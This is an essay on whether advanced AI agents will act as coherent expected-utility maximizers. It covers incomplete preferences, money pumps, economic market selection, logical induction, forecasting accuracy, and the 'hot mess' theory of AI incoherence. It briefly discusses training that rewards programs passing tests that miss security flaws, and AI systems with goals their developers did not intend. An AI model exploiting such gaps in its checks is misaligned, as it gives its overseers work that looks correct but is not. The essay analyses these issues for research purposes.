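Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* objects to the argument's treatment of completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars would make it prefer that pot. But the agent may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

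No utility function can represent these preferences. The egg and the album would need the same utility, since the agent prefers neither to the other. The egg with a dollar would need a higher utility than the egg alone, and therefore than the album, but the agent doesn't prefer it to the album.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers to swap them for the album, and the agent might agree because it has no preference. The trader then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent might agree again, which would leave it with the egg but without the dollar.

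The agent could refuse either trade without acting against its preferences. Thornley proposes that the agent protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it previously turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent won't accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album.

Following this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the trades. Suppose it turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences if it ruled out B for being worse than A, leaving only C, which the agent likes even less than B. But by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

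John Wentworth suggested a simpler policy of trading only for something the agent strictly prefers. This also defeats Chang's money pump, but it can make the agent miss gains. Suppose the agent has the egg, and a trader will offer the egg plus a dollar only after the agent accepts the album. The agent refuses the album and never gets the dollar.

Thornley's objection affects the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

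Gustafsson has a second money pump for completeness, which relies on the principle that only the outcomes an agent can still reach affect whether a choice is rational, so it shouldn't matter that the agent once turned down the egg and the dollar. Thornley answers that we are trying to predict what advanced AI will do, and an AI has a good reason to take past refusals into account if this protects it from losses. But the AI has to remember those refusals, so if someone restarts the system between the two trades and keeps no record, the trader can still take the dollar.

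Shah disagreed with the title of Thornley's post and offered a short theorem as a counterexample. If an agent can say how much it would pay to move from any situation to any other, and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences are transitive. Thornley accepted the proof but said it doesn't establish expected-utility maximization, and Shah had already noted that it assumes completeness. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's earlier Arbital essay complains that critics focus on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem when it isn't the main coherence theorem. One alternative is the complete class theorem, under which a policy maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution if and only if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. But this theorem also assumes complete and transitive preferences, so Thornley's objection still applies.

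In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen turns the policy into a formal rule. The agent compares whole plans, rules out any it likes less than another available plan, and won't switch to a plan it likes less than an earlier alternative. Petersen proves that an agent planning ahead this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the world.

After enough choices, the rule might constrain the agent so much that it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. He proves that an agent that doesn't know its future options always keeps some gaps in its preferences, however many choices it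 faces. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that this redefines the problem, since an agent that commits to a plan at the start has done all its trammelling at once.

For a forecaster, the gap matters most before the mule sets off. An indifferent mule would be just as hard to predict at that point, but we could tell the two apart by adding a little hay. The indifferent mule would then reliably choose the hay, but the mule with a gap might not.

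Gaps also make an agent's choices harder to predict when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and the second box also contains a dollar. Both boxes offer an even chance of each item, so the dollar seems to make the second box better. But however the coin lands, the agent will be comparing the egg with the album, and the dollar won't be enough to make it prefer the second box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent must choose the second box, but a rival principle permits either. So even if we knew an agent was rational and had gaps, we might need to settle this philosophical dispute before we could predict its choice.

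### Where the pressure is strongest

Yudkowsky lists several ways a powerful agent might stay visibly incoherent. There are so many possible designs for a mind that his argument probably doesn't apply to some of them. There may be an undiscovered method of reasoning that is better than probability theory and decision theory. Training might produce a very capable agent that is still incoherent in some way, though the agent's attempts to improve itself would also have to leave that incoherence in place. An agent also has no reason to remove incoherence that never harms it.

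Yudkowsky also considers a system that is powerful because it runs known algorithms on a huge amount of computing hardware, while its developers stop it from modifying itself or building other agents. Current language models fit part of this description, since most can't rewrite their own weights, but their developers keep optimizing them. He concludes that a safety plan shouldn't depend on an advanced AI becoming coherent unless the plan has a fallback.

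Bales thinks a weaker claim is plausible: AI systems will come closer to maximizing expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations that they encounter often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Given Grace's conditions, we should expect the pressure to be strongest where losses are frequent, visible and easy to remove.

For example, a company might use an AI system to make 10,000 purchases a day. If the system keeps selling parts for $10 and buying them back for $15, the company will soon notice the loss, and the developers can correct it by giving the system a consistent price. The same system might also advise a government on evacuations once every few years, and value a life at $2 million in one emergency and $9 million in the next. Perhaps nobody will ever compare the two recommendations, so we should expect an expected-utility model to predict the system's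 purchases better than its advice.

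## What economics learned from treating firms and traders as if rational

Standard economic theory assumes that a firm maximizes its profit, but managers rarely have the information or tools to calculate how. After the Second World War, several economists argued that managers didn't need to do the calculation, because competition would leave only the firms that behaved as if they had.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) showed how competition could make behavior look rational without anyone planning ahead. In its example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict that soon only the travelers on it will still be driving. If the gas stations move to another road, the traffic pattern will change, even though no traveler has changed course.

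Alchian argued that an economist can predict how the whole set of firms will change without being able to say what any particular firm will do. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor will now have lower costs than the others and a better chance of surviving, so the average surviving firm will use less labor.

Alchian also argued that a firm can survive with positive profits, even if they are below the maximum. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, so competition need not produce profit maximizers. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is jogging.

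### The expert billiard player

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He thought we could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the geometry and physics, measures every angle by eye and does the calculations instantly. No player does this, but someone who couldn't get roughly the same results wouldn't be an expert. Similarly, he argued that a business that doesn't come close to maximizing its returns will lose resources and eventually close.

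His reasoning implies that the ideal model predicts better as skill grows, since a novice's ball often doesn't go where the formulas would send it. But the formulas only tell us how to sink a given ball in a given pocket. If three balls are equally easy to sink, we need to know more about the player to predict which one he'll choose.

Friedman held that we should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by how realistic its assumptions are. He considered it part of the theory to specify where it works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, works well for a ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. He also wanted to compare a theory's errors with those of its rivals. He held his own evidence about firms to a lower standard, relying partly on the fact that economists had long used the profit-maximizing model without replacing it. But they might have kept it because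 it was convenient.

Another economist, Tjalling Koopmans, objected that if natural selection is our reason for believing in profit maximization, we should model the selection itself. Selection leads to profit maximization only in some circumstances.

### Shoppers and traders who choose at random

In 1962, Gary Becker showed that one of the best-known predictions of rational choice theory doesn't require people to be rational. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) describes Becker's shopper, who chooses at random among all the combinations of goods she can afford.

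Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on bread and fruit, which both cost $1 a unit, and every way of dividing the money is equally likely. On average she buys 6 loaves. If bread rises to $2, she still spends an average of half her money on it, so she buys 3 loaves on average. If we compensate her for the higher price by raising her budget to $18, enough to buy 6 loaves and 6 units of fruit, she still cuts back to an average of 4.5 loaves.

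According to Peck (2004), Becker's other irrational consumer tries to keep buying the same things whatever they cost. Market demand for a good still falls when its price rises, because some people can no longer afford what they used to buy.

So people buying less bread when it costs more is not evidence that they are rational. To test whether they are, we'd need a situation in which rational and random shoppers would behave differently. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used the random shopper as the alternative to rational choice.

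Becker's account of the market still relied on some rationality. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recalls Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker still assumed consumers take prices as given. Random choices by consumers don't explain where those prices come from.

Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human buyers and sellers in experimental auctions with "zero-intelligence" programs that made bids and offers at random. The programs couldn't buy for more than an item was worth to them or sell for less than it cost them. This constraint was enough to raise the auctions' allocative efficiency close to 100%, meaning that the traders together captured nearly all the possible gains from trade.

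Prices can be unpredictable even when allocative efficiency is high. If an item is worth $10 to a buyer and costs a seller $6, their combined gain from trading is $4 whether the price is $6.50 or $9.50. Economists dispute whether prices in these simulations settle near the theoretical level. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the efficiency result but finds that it depends crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the auction's rules.

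Becker's shoppers and these programs fit the ideal model only in aggregate. We can predict that shoppers will buy 3 loaves on average at $2 a loaf, but any one shopper is equally likely to spend any share of her $12 on bread. Someone forecasting an AI system usually wants to know what that system will do, so aggregate results are of limited help. They may be more useful for an economy of many AI systems, but only if the systems' errors tend to cancel out, and a million copies of the same system might all make the same mistake.

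### Two investors and a fair coin

Markets can also move money from people with inaccurate beliefs to people with accurate ones. Suppose two investors start with $1,000 each and bet all their wealth on every toss of a fair coin, at even odds. The first thinks heads has a probability of 0.5, so he puts half his money on heads and half on tails. The second thinks the probability is 0.6, so she puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails.

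The first investor puts half on each side, so she always gets back what she bet. The second puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails, so each head multiplies his wealth by 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. A head and a tail together leave him with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what he had.

| Heads in 100 tosses | First investor (belief 0.5) | Second investor (belief 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $1,000 | $2 |
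| 50 | $1,000 | $130 |
| 55 | $1,000 | $986 |
| 60 | $1,000 | $7,490 |

With 50 heads, the accurate investor ends up about 7.7 times richer. The average gap between their growth rates is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a set of beliefs q is from the true probabilities p:

D = Σ p × ln(p/q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

Over 100 rounds, the ratio of their wealth is typically e^(100 × 0.0204), or about 7.7.

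Luck can hide this gap for a while. The second investor comes out ahead if there are at least 56 heads, which happens about 14% of the time. Over 1,000 tosses, his chance of being ahead is less than 0.1%.

In Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), traders bet against each other, so their beliefs determine the odds. The price of a ticket that pays $1 on heads is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If our two investors start out equally rich, the ticket costs 55 cents. Once the accurate investor is 7.7 times richer, it costs about 51 cents. Each trader's share of the wealth changes exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probability that the trader's theory about the coin is true. The market price therefore matches the forecast of a Bayesian who began with these theories, even though no trader has to learn anything.

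### What the accurate trader needs in order to win

*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) showed that traders with accurate predictions prosper most if all traders are equally patient and choose how much to save. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) reached a similar result for complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible state of the world, provided that total resources stay within bounds. If resources grow or shrink fast enough, differences in how much traders value extra consumption can outweigh differences in accuracy.

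A less accurate investor can also win by saving more. Suppose the investor who believes 0.6 spends 2% of his wealth each round and the accurate investor spends 5% of hers. He loses about another 2% a round to bad bets, but that still leaves his total losses smaller than hers. In the long run he will own nearly everything, and the ticket on heads will cost 60 cents.

Even when traders are equally patient, the market selects the most accurate of them, who may still be wrong. If one trader puts the probability at 0.4 and another at 0.58, the ticket initially costs 49 cents, which is close to correct because their errors nearly cancel. As the trader who believes 0.58 accumulates the wealth, the price moves to 58 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that, in standard models, market selection removes the benefit of opposite biases balancing out.

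Among Bayesian traders whose theories include the truth, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate learn faster and drive out the rest. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gave a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's more general theorems, about when a trader will lose everything if traders can differ in patience and learning. The coin example doesn't depend on that theorem.

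The most important condition for predicting behavior is that people bet on their beliefs. If our second investor also has a false belief about earthquakes but nobody offers him a bet on them, he loses nothing by keeping it.

A false belief can even help the person who holds it. Blume and Easley describe a market with only one asset. One buyer correctly expects the asset to double his money each period, while another wrongly expects it to triple and therefore saves more. The accurate buyer can't bet against the optimist's forecast, and his share of their combined wealth falls from a half to less than 2% in ten periods. He has still saved the right amount given how much he values spending now, so a market can eliminate someone who fits the ideal model perfectly.

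The triviality objection also applies to beliefs. Blume and Easley prove that any sequence of forecasts fits some set of Bayesian beliefs. Without restrictions on what traders believe, almost any sequence of prices is possible. Economists can predict prices because they also assume that beliefs are accurate, and market selection supports that assumption only where the conditions for selection hold.

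### Noise traders and limits to arbitrage

Some economists doubt that markets get rid of bad traders even when bets are available. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann studied "noise traders", who act on signals that carry no information. In 1990 they showed that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than rational ones, because they take more risk. In 1991 they argued that overconfident traders could eventually dominate a market.

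Blume and Easley reply that a high expected return doesn't ensure survival. Suppose 1,000 overconfident gamblers each have a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and each repeatedly bets everything on heads at even odds. After ten tosses, only about six of them have any money, but each of those six has 1,024 times their original stake, so the group has about six times the money it started with. After 50 tosses, all of them have almost certainly lost everything.

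The 1991 argument in effect assumes an endless supply of gamblers, so there are always enough lucky ones to keep the group rich. Blume and Easley think we should instead follow a finite group over time. They also object that prices in the 1991 model don't respond to the traders. If overconfident traders came to dominate a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed traders could profit.

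But better-informed traders may not be able to wait long enough. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that professional investors who bet against mispriced assets mostly use other people's money. Suppose a fund knows that a $120 share is worth only $100, so it bets that the price will fall. If the price first rises to $140, the fund's clients see a large loss and may withdraw their money. If they do, the fund has to buy the share back at $140 to close its bet, which pushes the price even higher. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage, where arbitrage means trading to profit from a mispricing.

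So a mistake can persist even when every expert knows about it. A forecaster who correctly valued the share at $100, but assumed its price would soon return to that level, would predict the price wrongly.

### Why firms can keep known mistakes

Selection among firms has additional problems. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews work by Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson on when selection produces profit maximizers. In their model, prices are fixed, all firms can use the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. One way of running a firm is always the most profitable, so the firms that use it outgrow the others.

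If prices change as firms grow, there may be no such winner. For example, a crop may be very profitable when few farms plant it and unprofitable when most do. In a 2002 paper, Blume and Easley found that inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

Uncertainty creates another difficulty. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends will keep only a limited reserve and pay out the rest. A long enough run of losses will exhaust any limited reserve, so the firm will almost certainly fail eventually. Firms that keep more money than their owners would want have some chance of surviving forever. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms may be ones that don't maximize profits.

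Yudkowsky observes on Arbital that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had known for years was a mistake. Investors can bet against a badly run company, but that doesn't fix its management. He also notes that most companies don't use internal prediction markets or similar tools to choose among plans.

He cites no study of how common these mistakes are, and a jump in the share price shows only that investors expected the change to help. Investors can also sometimes profit by buying enough of a company to replace its management and fix its problems. This is expensive, so we should expect it to correct large mistakes more often than small ones. A forecaster could reasonably assume that an airline will try to fill its seats, but not that it has found the best way to board passengers.

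### From market selection to AI training

In a 2015 article in *Science*, the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman argued that AI systems may fit economists' models better than people do. AI researchers try to build agents that perceive their surroundings and act to achieve specified goals. Such an agent would closely resemble *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Parkes and Wellman called the artificial version *machina economicus*. They suggested that theories about how to design markets and other systems of rules might also suit AI agents better than humans.

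For example, in one kind of sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to her can do no better than to bid exactly that amount. People may not realize this, but a programmer can easily write software that always bids that way.

Parkes and Wellman's argument depends on AI researchers succeeding, or at least coming close. In the auction, the program makes the right bid because someone worked it out in advance. Developers train a language model rather than writing its choices by hand, so how well it fits the ideal model depends on what the training rewards.

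The first stage of a language model's training is similar to the coin bets. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. If an investor bets all her money at fixed odds, dividing it among the outcomes in proportion to her beliefs, the logarithm of her wealth changes in the same way. In both cases, inaccurate beliefs lower the average result by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the believed ones.

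An investor can decline to bet, but a language model has to predict at every step, and developers score trillions of its predictions. This puts strong, constant pressure on the model to predict text accurately, but less pressure on it to hold accurate beliefs about the world, because people write false things. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same misconception, the best prediction of the next word will often repeat it too.

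In later training, developers often score complete attempts at a task, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. Alchian gave two conditions for such trial and error to reach the best result. We must be able to tell whether each attempt succeeded, and there must be a path to the best result that never requires getting worse. He illustrated a failure of the second condition with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which climbs to the top of one rock and can't reach the top of the mound without first climbing down. Tests meet the first condition for programs, but to meet it for advice about a 30-year investment, developers would need a way to judge the advice without waiting 30 years.

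Training can also go further than market selection. In the coin example, the market only moves wealth between investors with fixed beliefs, so the price can't end up more accurate than the best of them. Training changes the system itself. It can produce abilities that no earlier version had and continue after the system has overtaken all its competitors.

But a business can lose money from mistakes that nobody thought to measure. A company that sells software with a security flaw may lose customers when someone discovers the flaw years later. If developers score an AI system only on whether its programs pass a set of tests, and none of the tests checks for such a flaw, a program that contains one can still get full marks.

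## Incoherence that no human can exploit but that still spoils a forecast

Competition removes a mistake only if someone can profit from it, and training only if someone can give it a lower score. Whether someone can profit from an agent's incoherence depends on what they know and how much computation they can do.

Suppose an agent hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π and gives a 10% chance that it is a 7, which seems sensible. The agent will then buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker with a table of digits can look up the answer, then buy tickets from the agent if the digit is a 7 and sell them to the agent if it isn't. The agent is bound to lose, because nothing that happens in the world can change a digit of π. A bookmaker with neither the table nor a computer to work out the digit can't guarantee this profit.

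Under the standard axioms of probability, the agent is incoherent. If the digit is a 7, that is as much a truth of arithmetic as 1 + 1 = 2, and an agent that obeys the axioms must be just as certain of it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits Eells with the observation that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't in order to exploit the agent. An agent could be safe from every possible bookmaker only if it knew all the logical consequences of its beliefs, a condition philosophers call logical omniscience.

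No real system is logically omniscient. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that we can't expect estimates made with limited computation to follow the laws of probability, because following those laws itself takes computation. The useful question about an AI system is therefore which observers can exploit its incoherence.

### A market in unproved theorems

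Garrabrant and colleagues give an exact answer for one kind of observer. They imagine a reasoner who posts daily prices for tickets on mathematical claims. A ticket pays $1 if its claim is true, so a price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the claim a 50% chance. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proven claims.

The traders are computer programs that see the prices and place orders. A trader's running time can grow each day, but only as a polynomial in the number of days, so on day n it might take n² or n³ steps, but not 2ⁿ.

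A trader exploits the reasoner if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the theorem prover proves this claim on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk. By day 1,000 it has made $500, and its profit keeps growing without limit.

The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can meet this criterion. Each day, their algorithm considers a larger pool of traders and searches for prices at which the traders as a whole can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the definition requires traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change.

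A reasoner that meets the criterion, called a logical inductor, can learn a lot before it has proofs. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Long before it could finish the next run, the inductor eventually learns to assign the three possible outputs probabilities that add up to nearly 1. Otherwise, a trader could keep profiting by buying tickets on all three outputs when their total price was too low and selling them when it was too high.

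But the inductor's beliefs become perfectly coherent only after infinitely many days. On any particular day they may be inconsistent, and even absurd. If we set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on day 23, including the probability that 1 + 1 = 2, it would still be a logical inductor. A trader can make only a finite amount of money on day 23, and the criterion rules out only unlimited profits. A forecaster who assumed the inductor's beliefs were coherent that day would be wrong about almost everything.

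We also can't calculate when the inductor will become reliable. If a program could compute how long the inductor takes to reach any given level of confidence in any given theorem, we could use it to determine which claims are provable, and logicians have shown that no program can determine this.

The traders in this definition are also very unlike people. A program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n counts as efficient, although no existing computer could finish its second day of trading. In the long run, a logical inductor is safe even from strategies that no human could carry out, but a human might still make a million dollars from it next week and then stop.

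Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the polynomial limit isn't crucial to the definition. Allowing only faster traders gives a reasoner that needs less computation but misses more patterns.

### From beliefs to choices

Logical induction covers beliefs but not decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach to an agent that faces a long series of choices. In one of their examples, the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to a binary digit of π (0 or 1) that is too far along for anyone to calculate.

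The ideal model predicts that the agent will take the digit if it is a 1 and the 0.6 if it is a 0. This doesn't help a forecaster who can't calculate the digit either. We would expect a sensible agent to treat the digit as a coin toss worth 0.5 on average and take the 0.6.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, the agent considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict its reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to keep testing it by choosing the options it recommends, and can reject it only if the rewards fall short. For example, one hypothesis might always recommend the digit and predict a reward of 0.7. The tests will give about 0.5 on average, so the agent will learn to prefer the 0.6.

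Such an agent provably avoids sure losses in the limit. It may still choose badly for any finite time at the start, and what it learns depends on which hypotheses it considers. It also never stops testing the hypothesis that promises 0.7, though these tests become a vanishing share of its choices. A forecaster who always predicts that the agent will take the 0.6 will eventually be right nearly every time, but can't tell from the theory when that will begin.

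### The lemma and the two fallback claims

Yudkowsky's example of the theorem and the lemma shows the same dependence on the observer. The agent first assigns 30% to the theorem, then 50% to the pair, with no new outside evidence.

A mathematician who already knew the lemma would help could profit from this. She buys a $1 ticket on the theorem from the agent for 30 cents, asks about the pair, then sells the agent a $1 ticket on both claims for 50 cents. If both are true, the payouts cancel. If only the theorem is true, she collects an extra dollar, and if the theorem is false, neither ticket pays. She keeps at least 20 cents in every case. Someone who had never thought of the lemma would have no reason to expect the second price to be higher than the first.

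A forecaster can mispredict the agent without placing any bets. Anyone who heard the agent's first answer and applied the probability axioms would have predicted a second answer of at most 30%.

Bounded agents can't be perfectly coherent, so Yudkowsky suggests on Arbital two weaker claims that might still hold. One is that advanced agents will, as far as humans can tell, strictly obey some bounded version of Bayesian rationality that includes a theory of uncertainty about logic. The other is that humans won't be able to predict any large, specific violation of coherence.

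He finds the first claim quite plausible but says it leaves a large gap because it doesn't specify the bounded version. Logical induction is an obvious candidate, but it allows an agent to believe almost anything on a given day, and a forecaster needs to know what the agent will believe that day. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory also sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take.

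Yudkowsky therefore bases any practical conclusions on the second claim. He argues that a violation simple enough for humans to predict is also easy enough for the agent to remove, and that one large enough for humans to care about does enough damage to be worth removing.

He admits there may be an exception for incoherence that does the agent no harm at all, since fixing it wouldn't be worth even a tiny amount of computation. Humans might be able to predict this incoherence, but they couldn't use it to leave the agent with less than the outcome it most prefers.

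This loophole matters more for forecasting than for exploitation, because a violation can affect our interests even when the agent has no reason of its own to remove it. For example, an agent might not care which of two hospitals gets a shipment first, even though the order matters to the patients.

An agent can be impossible to exploit and still make the ideal model's forecasts less accurate than guesses. This possibility counts against Yudkowsky's statement that he didn't yet see a relevant case where it would be a mistake to treat an agent as coherent when we can't predict its violations of coherence.

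### Three forecasters and a list

Suppose an AI system buys parts from supplier A or supplier B. It has no settled preference between them, so it takes whichever is listed first. It may be indifferent, or it may have a preference gap like that of Thornley's agent with the egg and the album. Nobody can pump money out of it, because it won't pay even a cent to swap A for B or B for A.

The first forecaster has watched the system choose A 20 times, from lists where A happened to come first. She concludes that A has a higher utility for the system and gives it a 95% chance of being chosen next time. From then on, someone shuffles the lists, so A comes first half the time.

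We can compare forecasters by their log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are worse. The first forecaster's expected score is

0.5 × ln(0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.05) = −1.52

| Forecaster | Probability given to A | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a stable preference for A | 95% | −1.52 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | −0.69 |
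| Knows the rule and sees the list | 100% if A is first, otherwise 0% | 0 |

The first forecaster would have made a better prediction if she had ignored everything she knew about the system. The third predicts every choice but still can't profit by trading with the system. Someone else might, since supplier A would probably pay to be listed first. This wouldn't be a loss by the system's own preferences, because it is indifferent between the suppliers.

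A defender of the ideal model could fairly reply that it doesn't imply a 95% forecast. If the system is indifferent, expected-utility theory permits either choice and gives no reason to favor A. The first forecaster's mistake was to infer a preference from choices that had another cause. But forecasters usually have to learn an agent's utilities from its choices, and 20 choices of A look the same whether the system prefers A or just takes the first option. She could have checked which it was by reversing the list once or twice, a sensible test for language models because researchers have measured order effects in their choices.

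Yudkowsky mentions on Arbital corporate mistakes that investors have known about for years. These can spoil forecasts too. Someone who predicted each year that such a company would do what was best for its shareholders would be wrong each year, even though the information needed for a better forecast was public.

### When the ideal model is still the best guess

According to the efficiency view, we still have no better model than the ideal one if we can't predict how an agent will deviate from it. A correction based on a hunch is as likely to make the forecast worse as better.

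This is good advice when deviations are rare. Suppose the ideal model predicts one of two actions each time, and a forecaster always gives that action a 95% chance. The table shows her expected log score at different deviation rates. The last column shows her expected score if she knew the rate and matched her confidence to it, but didn't know which choices would deviate. A forecast of 50% always scores −0.69.

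| Choices that deviate | Always 95% | Confidence matched to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| 5% | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.50 |
| 35% | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| 50% | −1.52 | −0.69 |

If fewer than about 22% of choices deviate, the 95% forecast beats the coin. Above that, it does worse than knowing nothing.

We may not know which of a system's choices will deviate from the ideal model, or even how many will. A forecaster who knows only that 35% of the system's past choices deviated should lower her confidence in the model's predictions to 65%, even if she can't explain any of the deviations. She still uses the model to decide which action is more likely, but she gets her confidence from the system's record. When half the choices deviate, the model no longer helps her.

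An inconsistency is also more likely to spoil a forecast when it is large relative to the difference in value between the options. Suppose a system's valuations vary by up to 2 points in either direction. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, the system will always choose A, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the forecast. If B is worth 9, the system may choose B, and a forecast that it will choose A may be wrong.

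Even large errors may not matter if they average out. Suppose 10,000 deliveries each take 10 hours, and a system randomly estimates each one at 8 or 12 hours. Each estimate is off by 20%, but the total will typically be off by only about 200 hours in 100,000, or 0.2%. A forecaster can therefore predict the system's estimate of the total by assuming it is accurate, but can't predict its estimate for a single delivery that way.

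Errors don't average out if they have a common cause. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the share of true claims in a sequence converges, no efficient method can detect a predictable bias in a logical inductor's beliefs about those claims. This is close to Yudkowsky's epistemic efficiency. But they also describe a sequence in which the share never converges. The first claim depends on whether a distant digit of π is even, the next 10 all depend on another such digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on.

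If nobody can predict the digits, 50% is the right probability for every claim, and a logical inductor learns to assign it. But the last 1,000 of the first 1,111 claims are either all true or all false, so the inductor's record looks terrible after 1,111 claims. The next 10,000 may make it look just as bad in the opposite direction. A forecaster who expects a system's errors to cancel out therefore needs to know both the number of errors and the number of separate causes behind them.

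## The view that capable systems fail at random rather than in pursuit of a goal

If a system makes the same error every time, a forecaster can learn to expect that error, and may suspect that the system has a goal its developers didn't intend. But forecasters can't infer a system's goals from errors that vary at random from one attempt to the next. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that random errors will dominate as AI systems become more intelligent. He called this the hot mess theory, because humans are the smartest creatures we know of but are often a "hot mess" of changing goals and self-defeating behavior.

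Sohl-Dickstein argued against the idea that a superintelligent AI would pursue one goal with perfect consistency, like the paperclip maximizer. Maximizing a single utility function constrains behavior very strongly, and he expects the constraint to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

### A survey of 60 entities

Sohl-Dickstein first tested the theory with an opinion survey, which Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group was asked, among other things, how well one could explain each entity's behavior as an attempt to optimize a single fixed utility function. None of the raters knew the hypothesis.

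The more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. This held among living creatures, among AI models and among institutions.

Sohl-Dickstein presented this as a pilot study. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. He also suggested that people might rate a crow as less coherent than a sea anemone only because they understand fewer of the crow's actions.

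Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised further problems. People tend to list institutions they have heard of, and an institution may become well known for being either clever or single-minded. They tend to leave out institutions that are neither, so the clever ones they list may look less single-minded even if the two qualities are unrelated. A wider range of abilities also gives an agent more ways to look foolish. We call it a mistake when a person runs the heater on a cold day with the window open, but not when a thermostat does, because a thermostat can't close windows.

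### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein then worked with Hägele and colleagues to replace these opinions with a measurement. They gave AI models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

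Suppose a model writes a program many times, and we score each attempt 1 if it passes a certain test and 0 if it fails. If 90% of attempts pass, the average score is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
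| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

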